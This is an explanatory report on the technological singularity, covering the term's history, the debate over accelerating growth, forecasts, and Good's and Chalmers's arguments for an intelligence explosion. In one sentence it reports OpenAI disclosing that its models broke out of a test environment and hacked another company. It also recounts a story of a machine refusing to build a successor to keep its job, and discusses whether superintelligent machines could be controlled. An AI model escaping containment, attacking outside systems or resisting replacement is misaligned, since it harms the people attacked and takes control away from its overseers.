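# The Technological Singularity as a Reason to Steer the Future: The Argument and the Objections

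## What is meant by the singularity?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes too fast for people to predict or control, usually because machines have passed human intelligence and taken over the work of improving machines. Some people who take this possibility seriously argue that if machines may soon drive their own improvement, people should try beforehand to make the result a good one, because they may have little say afterwards. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued that even a small chance of such an event is reason to work out what forms it might take and whether anyone can push the outcome in a good direction. He listed a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible benefits, and an end to the human race among the dangers.

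The singularity thesis is a prediction that a singularity is plausible and would follow from machines improving machines. Steering is a policy of deliberately trying to raise the chance that transformative technology turns out well. Someone can believe the thesis but think steering is hopeless, or favour steering but think the thesis is false. How far the thesis supports steering depends on what "singularity" means, and writers have meant several different things by it since the 1950s.

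### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of the word in this connection is secondhand. The mathematician John von Neumann died in February 1957, and his friend Stanisław Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology. That progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. The sentence is Ulam's summary, and he does not say which of the two men chose the word. Later writers often print it as von Neumann's own speech, as the futurist David Wood does in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*

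Both men would have known the phrase from complex analysis, where an essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves so wildly that it comes arbitrarily close to every value. If Ulam had the technical meaning in mind, he was emphasizing unpredictability. He does not mention intelligent machines in the sentence. The statistician I. J. Good introduced them in a 1965 article, arguing that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion".

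Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, connected the word "singularity" with intelligent machines. He recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and he published a short piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes both the piece and the later interview in which he recalled the panel. Once people create intelligences greater than their own, he wrote in *Omni*, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was complaining partly as a writer that novelists could no longer extrapolate honestly to an interstellar future, and that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

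Ten years later, Vinge made the argument at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) compares the change with the rise of humankind. Animals adapt only about as fast as natural selection allows, while people run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments faster still would be similarly far ahead of people. Vinge named four ways to create them: intelligent computers, large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years predicting the event within thirty years, so Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

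Vinge thought that von Neumann had probably meant ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and he thought that without it the world would get more new technology than it could properly absorb. The essay also makes an early case for steering the future. Vinge doubted that anyone could prevent the singularity, but he held that people were free to set its initial conditions, much as a small push can determine where an avalanche starts. He admitted that the right push might be hard to identify.

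The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a much larger public with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Transpolitica quotes the book's definition of the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil expected human-level AI within decades, but this definition is based on the general pace of change and does not mention smarter-than-human machines. It is therefore closer to Ulam's sentence than to Vinge's essay.

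### Three schools and three senses

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people mashed these ideas into "Singularity paste". In a post for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, he separated three schools of thought and gave each a core claim and a much stronger one.

The accelerating change school, whose best-known member is Kurzweil, holds that technological change speeds up because new technology helps produce more technology. People intuitively expect about as much change in the future as they have already seen, so they underestimate how much is coming. The strong version of this view adds that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a technology such as AI will arrive.

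Vinge's event horizon school holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from anything before it. Its strong claim is that the future after the creation of a superhuman mind is absolutely unpredictable, because one would have to be at least as intelligent as that mind to know what it would do. Yudkowsky illustrated this with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, since a person would have to play at its level to know where it will move.

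Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence explosion school. Intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a positive feedback cycle. The strong claim is that if each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, the process grows like a nuclear chain reaction and produces minds far beyond the human level before physical limits stop it.

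Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to contradict each other. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast conflicts with the strong event horizon claim, which holds that nobody can forecast anything past that arrival. It also conflicts with the strong intelligence explosion claim, which implies that progress would speed up once much faster minds were doing the research, so the old curve would be too slow.

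One of the strong claims, that the future after superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable, would also undermine the practical idea, because no action now would be more likely than another to make that future good. The Deep Blue example does not show such complete unpredictability, since a weak player who cannot name the computer's next move can still predict with great confidence that it will win. Wood makes a similar point in Transpolitica with a nuclear bomb wired to a radioactive trigger. Nobody can tell when it will go off, but the result will clearly be terrible. Steering the future requires predicting only the broad outcome, which can be possible even when the details are unknown.

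Chalmers sorted the meanings differently. In the loose sense, a singularity is any accelerating technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, it is a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. In the core sense, it is an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one, whether or not speed or intelligence goes to infinity.

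The loose sense is very broad. According to Wood, Singularity University, which teaches courses on emerging technology, has used the word for little more than the disruption that follows when something like digital photography overtakes the film camera. The strict sense conflicts with physical limits. The core sense has the advantage of describing a mechanism, so a critic can say which step fails. From here on, "singularity" without a qualifier refers to the core sense.

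Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, treat the singularity as the end state, the intelligence explosion as the process leading to it, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism driving that process. Chalmers does not separate the end state from the process, but the difference matters little. In this report, recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, however much of the work people still do. The possible end result is usually called superintelligence, a system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

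### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The strict sense comes from mathematics and depends on the difference between exponential and hyperbolic growth, which popular accounts often blur. In exponential growth, a quantity *x* grows at a constant percentage rate, so d*x*/d*t* = *rx* and every doubling takes the same amount of time. The quantity becomes enormous but is finite on every date. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with the size of the quantity. The simplest case is d*x*/d*t* = *kx*², where doubling *x* also doubles its percentage growth rate. Each doubling then takes half as long as the last, so the formula reaches infinity on a definite date, called the finite-time singularity.

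The table compares two quantities that both start at 1. The exponential one grows at a steady rate of about 7% a year, doubling every ten years. The hyperbolic one follows *x* = 20/(20 − *t*).

| Year | Exponential: size | Hyperbolic: size | Hyperbolic: yearly growth rate at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10% |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 20% |
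| 18 | 3.5 | 10 | 50% |
| 19 | 3.7 | 20 | 100% |
| 19.9 | 4.0 | 200 | 1,000% |
| 20 | 4.0 | none | none |

For the first ten years the hyperbolic quantity is slightly behind, and an observer with noisy data from that decade could hardly tell the two apart. Its doublings take 10 years, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, for a total of 20 years.

Chalmers describes an AI version of the same sum, the "speed explosion", which he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose computers are designed by AI systems that run on them, and these designers need two years of work, as they experience it, to double the computers' speed. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so in this model an infinite number of doublings takes only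 four years.

Relativity, quantum mechanics and a finite supply of energy limit what a physical computer can do, so the doublings must stop before speed becomes infinite. At least one of the calculation's assumptions must therefore fail before year four, just as some part of the table's formula must fail before year 20. Vinge described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded". The formula does not determine at what level growth would stop. Growth might level off early, with machines only a little better than people, or it might continue until it met hard physical limits. Chalmers thought it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near those limits. If he is right, there is a great deal of room for improvement above the human level, though the algebra does not show whether a real process would use it.

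An exponential curve has no such date. No point on it is special, because any stretch looks like any other once the scale changes. A singularity on an exponential curve can therefore only be the period when change becomes too fast for people to follow, and different people will date that period differently.

### Claims in 2026 that it has begun

Several leaders of AI companies said in 2026 that the singularity had started or was close. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, drew the most attention when he said, "We're now, like, in the singularity," on a podcast released on 25 July, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company.

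ABC News's own explanation of the word, as the threshold at which the technology can improve itself, is close to the core sense. Altman's description points to the loose sense. According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he said that AI had been advancing along an exponential curve with no single tipping point. He had already written in June 2025 that humanity was "past the event horizon", but in the same essay he predicted what AI systems would do in 2026 and robots in 2027. Nobody who held the strong event horizon claim could make those forecasts. On the podcast he called the present a decisive period in which the curve "can go one way or another", so he too assumes that people can still affect the outcome.

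IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* reports that Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, had made a similar declaration in January. It does not quote him, and what he meant by the singularity is unclear. The article also reports that traders on the betting site Polymarket gave only an 11% chance that OpenAI would announce by the end of the year that it had achieved artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work. A bet on an announcement is weak evidence about the technology, but the odds suggest that few of those traders took Altman's remark as news of a superintelligence.

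Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, told finance officials at the October meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok that "the singularity is here". His use of the term is closer to the core sense. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) describes the loop he had in mind, in which better AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and these improvements allow more capable AI. It quotes him as saying that the year had brought "convincing evidence" that this was beginning. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) relays a more guarded Reuters account, according to which Clark spoke of growing evidence of a singularity where AI development outpaces human control.

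People are still part of Clark's loop. In May he put the chance of an AI system training a more powerful successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026). Unless he had changed his mind by October, he was announcing the start of a process that he expected to run without people only later. The extreme economic scenario he presented is also far from a singularity in the strict sense. US output would rise from about $31 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030, which is roughly 9% growth a year.

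Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a weaker claim in May. Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI* reports that he said humanity was in the foothills of the singularity, which implies that it is near but still ahead. The same report says that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed talk of a singularity as speculation. All of these men sell AI or the chips it runs on, so their remarks are better evidence of how the industry now uses the word than of whether an intelligence explosion is under way.

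## Is technological change accelerating?

The argument for a coming singularity often starts with history. If the pace of change has been rising for thousands of years, a further rise driven by AI would continue an old pattern. Otherwise, the singularity thesis has to rest entirely on what machines can do to improve themselves. A rising pace here means that each doubling takes less time than the last, whereas in steady exponential growth every doubling takes the same time.

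### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) gave the best-known version of the historical argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, which treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He argued that each stage of an evolutionary process supplies more capable tools for the next, so progress speeds up, and that success attracts money and effort, which speeds it up further.

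Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. For each machine, he plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. He used a scale on which steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and the points curved upward. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

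The chart runs from the mechanical calculators of the 1890 US census through machines built from relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Kurzweil called each of these five methods a paradigm. Each paradigm follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then leveling off as the method nears its limits. Another method then takes over, and the successive S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth. He expected the shrinking of transistors to reach its limit by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to become the sixth paradigm.

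A small model explains the upward bend. Suppose that computing power per dollar, *V*, is proportional to *W*, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. If computers help to produce that knowledge, so that d*W*/d*t* is proportional to *V*, both quantities grow exponentially. Kurzweil then added spending on computers, *N*, which grows exponentially and independently of *W*. Now d*W*/d*t* is proportional to *N* × *V*, so the percentage growth rate of *W* is proportional to *N*. *W* and *V* therefore grow doubly exponentially, which means that their growth rate itself grows exponentially.

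Doubly exponential growth has no vertical asymptote. The formula Kurzweil fitted to his data implies a doubling time of about four years in 1900, 1.2 years in 2000 and, if the formula still held, about four months in 2100. The doubling time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so only a finite number of doublings fits before any given date. More generally, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that a family of growth paths outruns every exponential without reaching infinity at any finite time.

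Kurzweil accepted this, writing that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". Such a curve does not give a date for a singularity, so he based his dates on when he expected machines to match and then far exceed human intelligence. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives his two best-known dates: 2029 for AI that can do everything a human can, and 2045 for a billionfold increase in human intelligence through merging with machines.

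### S-curves and the choice of milestones

The early part of an S-curve is almost impossible to tell from an exponential. Ord gives the standard equation, d*A*/d*t* = *kA* − *kA*²/*K*. While *A* is far below the ceiling *K*, the second term is negligible and growth looks exponential. As *A* approaches *K*, the second term cancels more of the first and growth slows to a stop. Someone who sees only the early data cannot tell where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

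Kurzweil replies that critics look at one paradigm when they should look at the whole sequence. He conceded that matter and energy set an ultimate limit on computation but did not expect anyone to come near it this century. For computing, the record supports him. By 2001, a new paradigm had replaced the old one four times, and an updated version of his chart shows the growth continuing with Nvidia's graphics processors. But four replacements in one industry are weak evidence for a law about technology in general, and other industries look different. In aeronautics, no new paradigm has yet taken over. The economist Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, points out that the moon landing and the Boeing 747 are half a century old, and that aeronautics had changed far more in the half-century before them.

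Kurzweil also applied his law to the whole history of life, using a list of milestones that runs from the first cells through the Cambrian explosion, early humans, fire and the wheel to the World Wide Web. The gaps between them shrink from billions of years to a few years. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis objected to inferring acceleration from such lists. People know recent events in more detail, so recent milestones crowd together, and the compiler must judge which events are comparable, such as the Web and the wheel. Modis combined many published lists into one and found that an S-curve fitted it about as well as an exponential did. On the S-curve, change was fastest around the end of the twentieth century and would slow afterward.

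To answer the charge that he had hand-picked his milestones, Kurzweil plotted fifteen lists from different authors together in his 2005 book, and the same pattern appeared. This addresses the quirks of any one author but not a bias they all share, and they all lived in the recent period, where the listed milestones are most crowded.

Kurzweil has claimed that the whole twentieth century amounted to twenty years of progress at the pace of 2000, and that people would make that much progress again in fourteen years and then in seven. The historian Michael Bess objects in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to one of his books, that this quickly becomes absurd. It would if the halving went on forever, because 14 + 7 + 3½ + … adds up to 28, so infinite progress would arrive in 2028. But Kurzweil's 2001 essay has the rate of progress doubling about every decade. At that pace, successive twenty-year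 portions of progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The second of these is about half the first, but later times shrink more and more slowly, and their sum has no limit. The weaker point in Kurzweil's claim is the unit, since nobody knows how to measure a "year of progress" in 1850 or 2050.

### Population and world output

Measuring population and economic output avoids that difficulty, because it doesn't require deciding which inventions count. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer explained why both might accelerate. An invention takes the same effort to create however many people use it, so a larger population, with more potential inventors, should improve technology faster. For most of history, better technology also increased the population rather than income per person. Population growth therefore led to more inventions, which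 allowed the population to grow further.

In the simplest version, technology grows at the rate *gp*, where *p* is population and *g* is research output per person. Population can grow only as fast as technology allows, so its growth rate is proportional to *p* too. This is hyperbolic growth, and Kremer noted that it would produce an infinite population in finite time if nothing interrupted it.

The estimates he assembled fit the prediction for nearly all of human history. Population grew by less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC. It grew by 0.037% a year from then until AD 1, by 0.073% a year until 1600, and by about 2% a year in the 1960s. The early numbers are rough, but growth was so slow then that even a large proportional error would be tiny in absolute terms.

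Kremer also found a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut five regions off from one another. If larger populations invent faster, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology by 1500, and they did. The Old World had the most advanced technology and about 4.9 people per square kilometre. The Americas, with cities and elaborate calendars, had 0.36, and Australia, with hunters and gatherers, had 0.026. Tasmania lacked even the boomerang and fire-making, and on tiny Flinders Island the population had died out. If the technology ranking were random, it would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching the ranking by size. This is better evidence than a well-fitting curve because it tests the mechanism, though there were only five regions and they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

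In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had already fitted such a curve, a hyperbola, to 24 population estimates covering about 2,000 years. They announced, apparently tongue in cheek, that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), their equation was more accurate than many professional projections through the 1970s and 1980s, and actual population fell below its predictions only around 1993. The date is now a few weeks away, and the world has a little over 8 billion people. The United Nations expects population to peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, as Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026) reports.

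World output shows a similar long-run rise, but economists disagree about its shape. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, argued that the economy grows at a steady exponential rate for a very long time, then switches to a much faster one, rather than accelerating smoothly. His preferred model has three such modes, which he compared with the earlier growth of animal brains.

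| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about AD 2020 |

In the table, each economic mode grows more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If the next switch resembled earlier ones, the world economy would start to double every week or two, and Hanson thought that this could happen within a century. The abstract of Hanson's later version puts the doubling time in days and says that the data suggest this only "weakly". That caution is appropriate, because the forecast extrapolates from two or three past switches. The table also gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years, which would take growth of about 12% a year, and world output has never grown that fast for that long. Hanson attributed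 the gap to a slow switch from farming to industry that was still under way, but two decades later the faster growth had not appeared.

Roodman took the opposite approach and fitted a single accelerating process to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. He included random shocks, such as plagues and bursts of invention, partly in the hope that infinite output would become only one possible outcome. But when he simulated the future from 2019, output still went to infinity in practically every run, with a median year of 2047 and a margin of 16 years either way. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a forum post by a colleague of his, restates the model's forecast in more usable terms, as a 50% chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

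Nobody takes the model's prediction of infinite output literally. Roodman notes that innovations take time to spread, which rules this out, though output could still become enormous. He also tested the model by fitting it only to data before a certain date, simulating what should come next, and comparing the simulations with actual output. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than at least 90% of the simulations, and the four values since 1990 were all low by comparison. These clustered misses suggest that the industrial revolution was a real break, as Hanson's modes imply, and that growth since 1990 has been slower than the long-run pattern predicts.

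Several decades of steady growth count against smooth acceleration but are normal if growth comes in modes, in which case the next jump may come with little warning. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects that sometime in the next century or so the economy will shift, within a span of about five years, to doubling every month or faster.

These studies are less independent than they look. Kremer and Hanson drew largely on the same population estimates, and Hanson took his output series from the economist Brad DeLong, who had built it from population figures. Before about 1800 most people lived near subsistence, so estimates of world output for those millennia mostly reflect population. Roodman acknowledges this about his own series, whose first entry is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*,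 an essay critical of the hyperbolic reading, he conceded that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may give no more insight than ordinary argument. He still defended modeling the randomness explicitly, because a curve plus an unspecified error can be made to fit any history.

### The slowdown since the mid-twentieth century

World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. Growth in world output has slowed too. *Hyperbolic growth*, a post that uses DeLong's figures, lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: 1,000 years, then about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975. The next took 20 years, and the one after that was taking longer still. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that growth steadied much earlier in the richest countries, where output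 per person has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years.

The past 150 years in rich countries therefore show no acceleration in living standards. Kremer's model can explain this without changing his account of earlier history. Past a certain level of income, people choose to have fewer children, so extra output no longer leads to extra inventors, and the feedback loop that drove the acceleration breaks. Davidson argues that this change, together with standard growth theory, accounts for both the ten thousand years of acceleration and the recent steady growth. The forum post on Roodman's model adds that new ideas take more and more effort to find, so even steady growth requires a growing number of researchers.

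On this view, growth would accelerate again if output could once more be used to produce more inventors. AI is the obvious candidate, since a company can build more computers and run more copies of a program without waiting for a new generation to grow up. The singularity thesis can therefore survive the slowdown, but the historical trend no longer supports it by itself, because the trend ended when higher output stopped producing more inventors.

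The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that computers were already restarting the acceleration. His paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, starts from the idea that cheap computing can speed up the whole economy only if it can replace other goods or workers. If consumers readily switch to information goods as these get cheaper, they should spend a growing share of their money on them. If machines readily replace workers, the share of income going to the owners of capital should rise towards 100%, and productivity growth should pick up.

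Most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative. Spending did not shift towards the goods whose prices were falling fastest, and productivity growth showed no lasting rise. A few measures did move in the predicted direction, including capital's share of income. But he calculated that at recent rates they would need roughly a century to reach the levels a singularity requires, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

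His data mostly predate modern AI systems, so they show only that the computers of the late twentieth century did not start an economic singularity, and few people now claim that they did. Hanson's account suggests that national statistics could also miss the early part of a real transition, because a new growth mode begins as a small, fast-growing sector inside the old economy and may be well established before it visibly changes total growth. But people could use the same reasoning to explain away any lack of evidence, so it supports the singularity thesis only if someone can identify the fast-growing sector and measure it.

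### Predicted dates and current forecasts

Forecasters have predicted dates for the singularity, or for the machines that would start it, since the 1960s. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would match the processing power of the human brain by about 2010, and he expected robots to begin evolving into a new kind of species around 2030 to 2040. In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky, then a teenager, predicted that the singularity would occur in 2021.

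| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Prediction | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine before 2001, more likely than not | Did not happen |
| Moravec | 1988 | Brain-level computing power by about 2010 | Happened early, by his own estimate of the brain |
| Moravec | 1988 | New robot species from about 2030–2040 | Open |
| Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open for four more years |
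| Yudkowsky | 1996 | Singularity by 2021 | Did not happen |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | Human-level AI by 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Singularity in 2045 | Open |

Both predictions about machine intelligence whose dates have passed were wrong. The prediction that came true was about hardware, and human-level intelligence did not arrive with it. Kurzweil's shorter-range forecasts show a similar split. In 2001 he expected that by 2010 a supercomputer would reach 20 million billion calculations a second, his estimate for one human brain. Judging by the Top500 ranking, that happened two or three years late, which is a good result for a ten-year forecast. The smooth trends in computing prices that helped him forecast hardware were of very little help with medicine, and his 1999 prediction that life expectancy would exceed one hundred by 2019 was badly wrong.

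Vinge responded to the complaint that the singularity is always thirty years away. The complaint applies to Good and, roughly, to Yudkowsky, but not to Kurzweil, who has predicted since 1999 that human-level AI will arrive in 2029. That date is now three years away, so it will soon be clear whether he was right.

Forecasts made in 2026 differ by about two decades. Jack Clark's, among the earliest, is a 60% chance that an AI system will train its successor without human help by the end of 2028. In July 2026, the community forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first fully general one. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported much later median dates for artificial general intelligence: 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with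 outstanding records of prediction. Both dates assume that artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100.

Part of the gap comes from the definitions. The institute asked about AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, a much higher bar than "weakly general". Clark's forecast is about a system that can train its successor, which might still be poor at law or accounting. None of these forecasts is for the singularity itself, and someone could accept the earliest while doubting that an intelligence explosion would follow. The superforecasters' 2047 matches the median year in Roodman's model only by coincidence, since his date comes from a curve through twelve thousand years of output and theirs is a judgement about AI.

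### From past trends to future ones

The growth rate that people now think of as normal is very recent, so the singularity thesis cannot be dismissed on the grounds that growth has always been about this fast. A person in 1700 who assumed that the economy would keep doubling every few centuries would have been wrong. Growth far above today's rate would be strange, but the present would have seemed at least as strange to someone in the Middle Ages.

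The historical record is not enough to determine how the curve will continue. Roodman's formula leads to an explosion around the middle of this century, Hanson's modes lead to a sudden jump at some unknown point, and an S-curve leads to a plateau, yet all three can fit the past data closely. Roodman also tried a version of his model in which growth uses up natural resources, and output shot up and then collapsed. He concluded from this range of outcomes that the human economy is unstable over the long run, so people should try to make the bad paths less likely and the good ones more likely. This argument for steering does not depend on knowing which path is coming.

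A trend is a good guide to the future as long as its cause keeps operating. Von Foerster's curve matched population growth while more food and better technology meant more people, and it failed when families became smaller. Any new acceleration would have to come from machines that invent things, which did not exist for nearly all of the twelve thousand years in Roodman's data. Whether they could restart the acceleration depends on how well AI systems can do research and how much each improvement helps with the next.

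## Why might machines that design machines cause an intelligence explosion?

People did nearly all the design work on twentieth-century computers and AI systems, so these machines improved only as fast as people could think of improvements. If a machine became better at this work than its makers, they could hand the work over to it, and the machines it designed might be better designers still. I. J. Good made this argument in the 1960s. Chalmers and another philosopher, Nick Bostrom, later restated it in ways that make its assumptions clearer.

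### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

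Chalmers quotes this passage but stops just before the proviso. Whether people could safely stop inventing depends on the proviso, but the explosion does not, since a disobedient machine could design a successor as well as an obedient one. Good expected people to learn how to control the machine by asking it, but a machine would already have to be fairly cooperative to give an honest and complete answer. People would therefore need to solve much of the control problem before they asked, and Good did not explain how.

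Good thought such a machine could do enormous good or enormous harm. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. C. F. Carter had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and Good suggested that the machine would be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". But he said he was uncertain whether its value would be positive or negative, because it might also make the human race redundant.

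Three years earlier, Good (1962) had described the process more concretely in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times as much to reach that of a human baby. For a little more money, they would reach that of the baby Newton and beyond. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

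The argument depends heavily on the last step, from ordinary intelligence to genius, being cheap. B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied in 1965 that if people could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, though he gave no calculation for the factor of two.

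Good's argument, which an article on Gizmodo calls "a simple and elegant proof", is elegant but relies on several things that he did not prove. The most obvious is that people can build the first ultraintelligent machine, which does not follow from defining one. The definition also compares the machine with any one person, but thousands of people, drawing on decades of earlier work, would have built it. The machine might outdo each of them without outdoing all of them together. Good partly answered this in his 1962 essay, where he wrote that machines could link up and act as one, while human committees have to communicate through speech, which is slow.

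The biggest gap in the argument comes after the first step. If a machine is the best its makers could produce, and it is a better designer than they are, it can design something better than itself. For the process to continue, each new machine must be a better designer than the last by a useful margin. Good considered whether machine intelligence might have a "ceiling", and wondered whether a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organize, just as some companies and countries are too large to run well. He thought it "odds on" that the ceiling did not exist. One of the book's editors cautioned that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them.

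Good considered whether a machine would help to replace itself. He had read a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. This is a reasonable answer for a selfish machine, but it doesn't cover a machine that has no interest in improving itself or one whose owners forbid it to.

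### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers split the argument into premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. In his terminology, AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

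| Premise | Claim | Time allowed | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | There will be AI | "Before long": within centuries | Brain emulation and evolution |
| Extension | If there is AI, there will be AI+ | "Soon after": within decades | Extendible methods |
| Amplification | If there is AI+, there will be AI++ | "Soon after": within decades | The proportionality thesis |

If all three premises are true, there will be AI++ within a few centuries at most. Chalmers chose long periods to make the premises easier to accept, though he thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the last two steps. Because these periods are so long, the conclusion could be true even if superintelligence arrived gradually over a human lifetime, which few people would call an explosion.

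Every premise also carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational, such as people deciding not to build AI+, governments banning it, or AI+ systems seeing no advantage in creating successors. Chalmers did not count every obstacle as a defeater, because the argument would then amount only to the claim that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it. If intelligence stops improving because better designs are too hard to find, for example, that is not a defeater, and the argument fails.

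He considered motivational defeaters the most likely kind. But when he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the government would probably not try to prevent AI+, since that would make it more likely that a foreign power developed it first.

Chalmers's main support for the equivalence premise is the emulation argument. He reasoned that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would count as AI. Several philosophers have objected that computation cannot reproduce human thought, or that a program could behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers answered the first objection by pointing out that an artificial system need not be an ordinary computer. If the brain uses some special physical process, engineers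 could use it too. He answered the second by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, because a system that produced superintelligent work would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. The remaining objection is that some nonphysical process drives human behaviour, but he saw little evidence for that.

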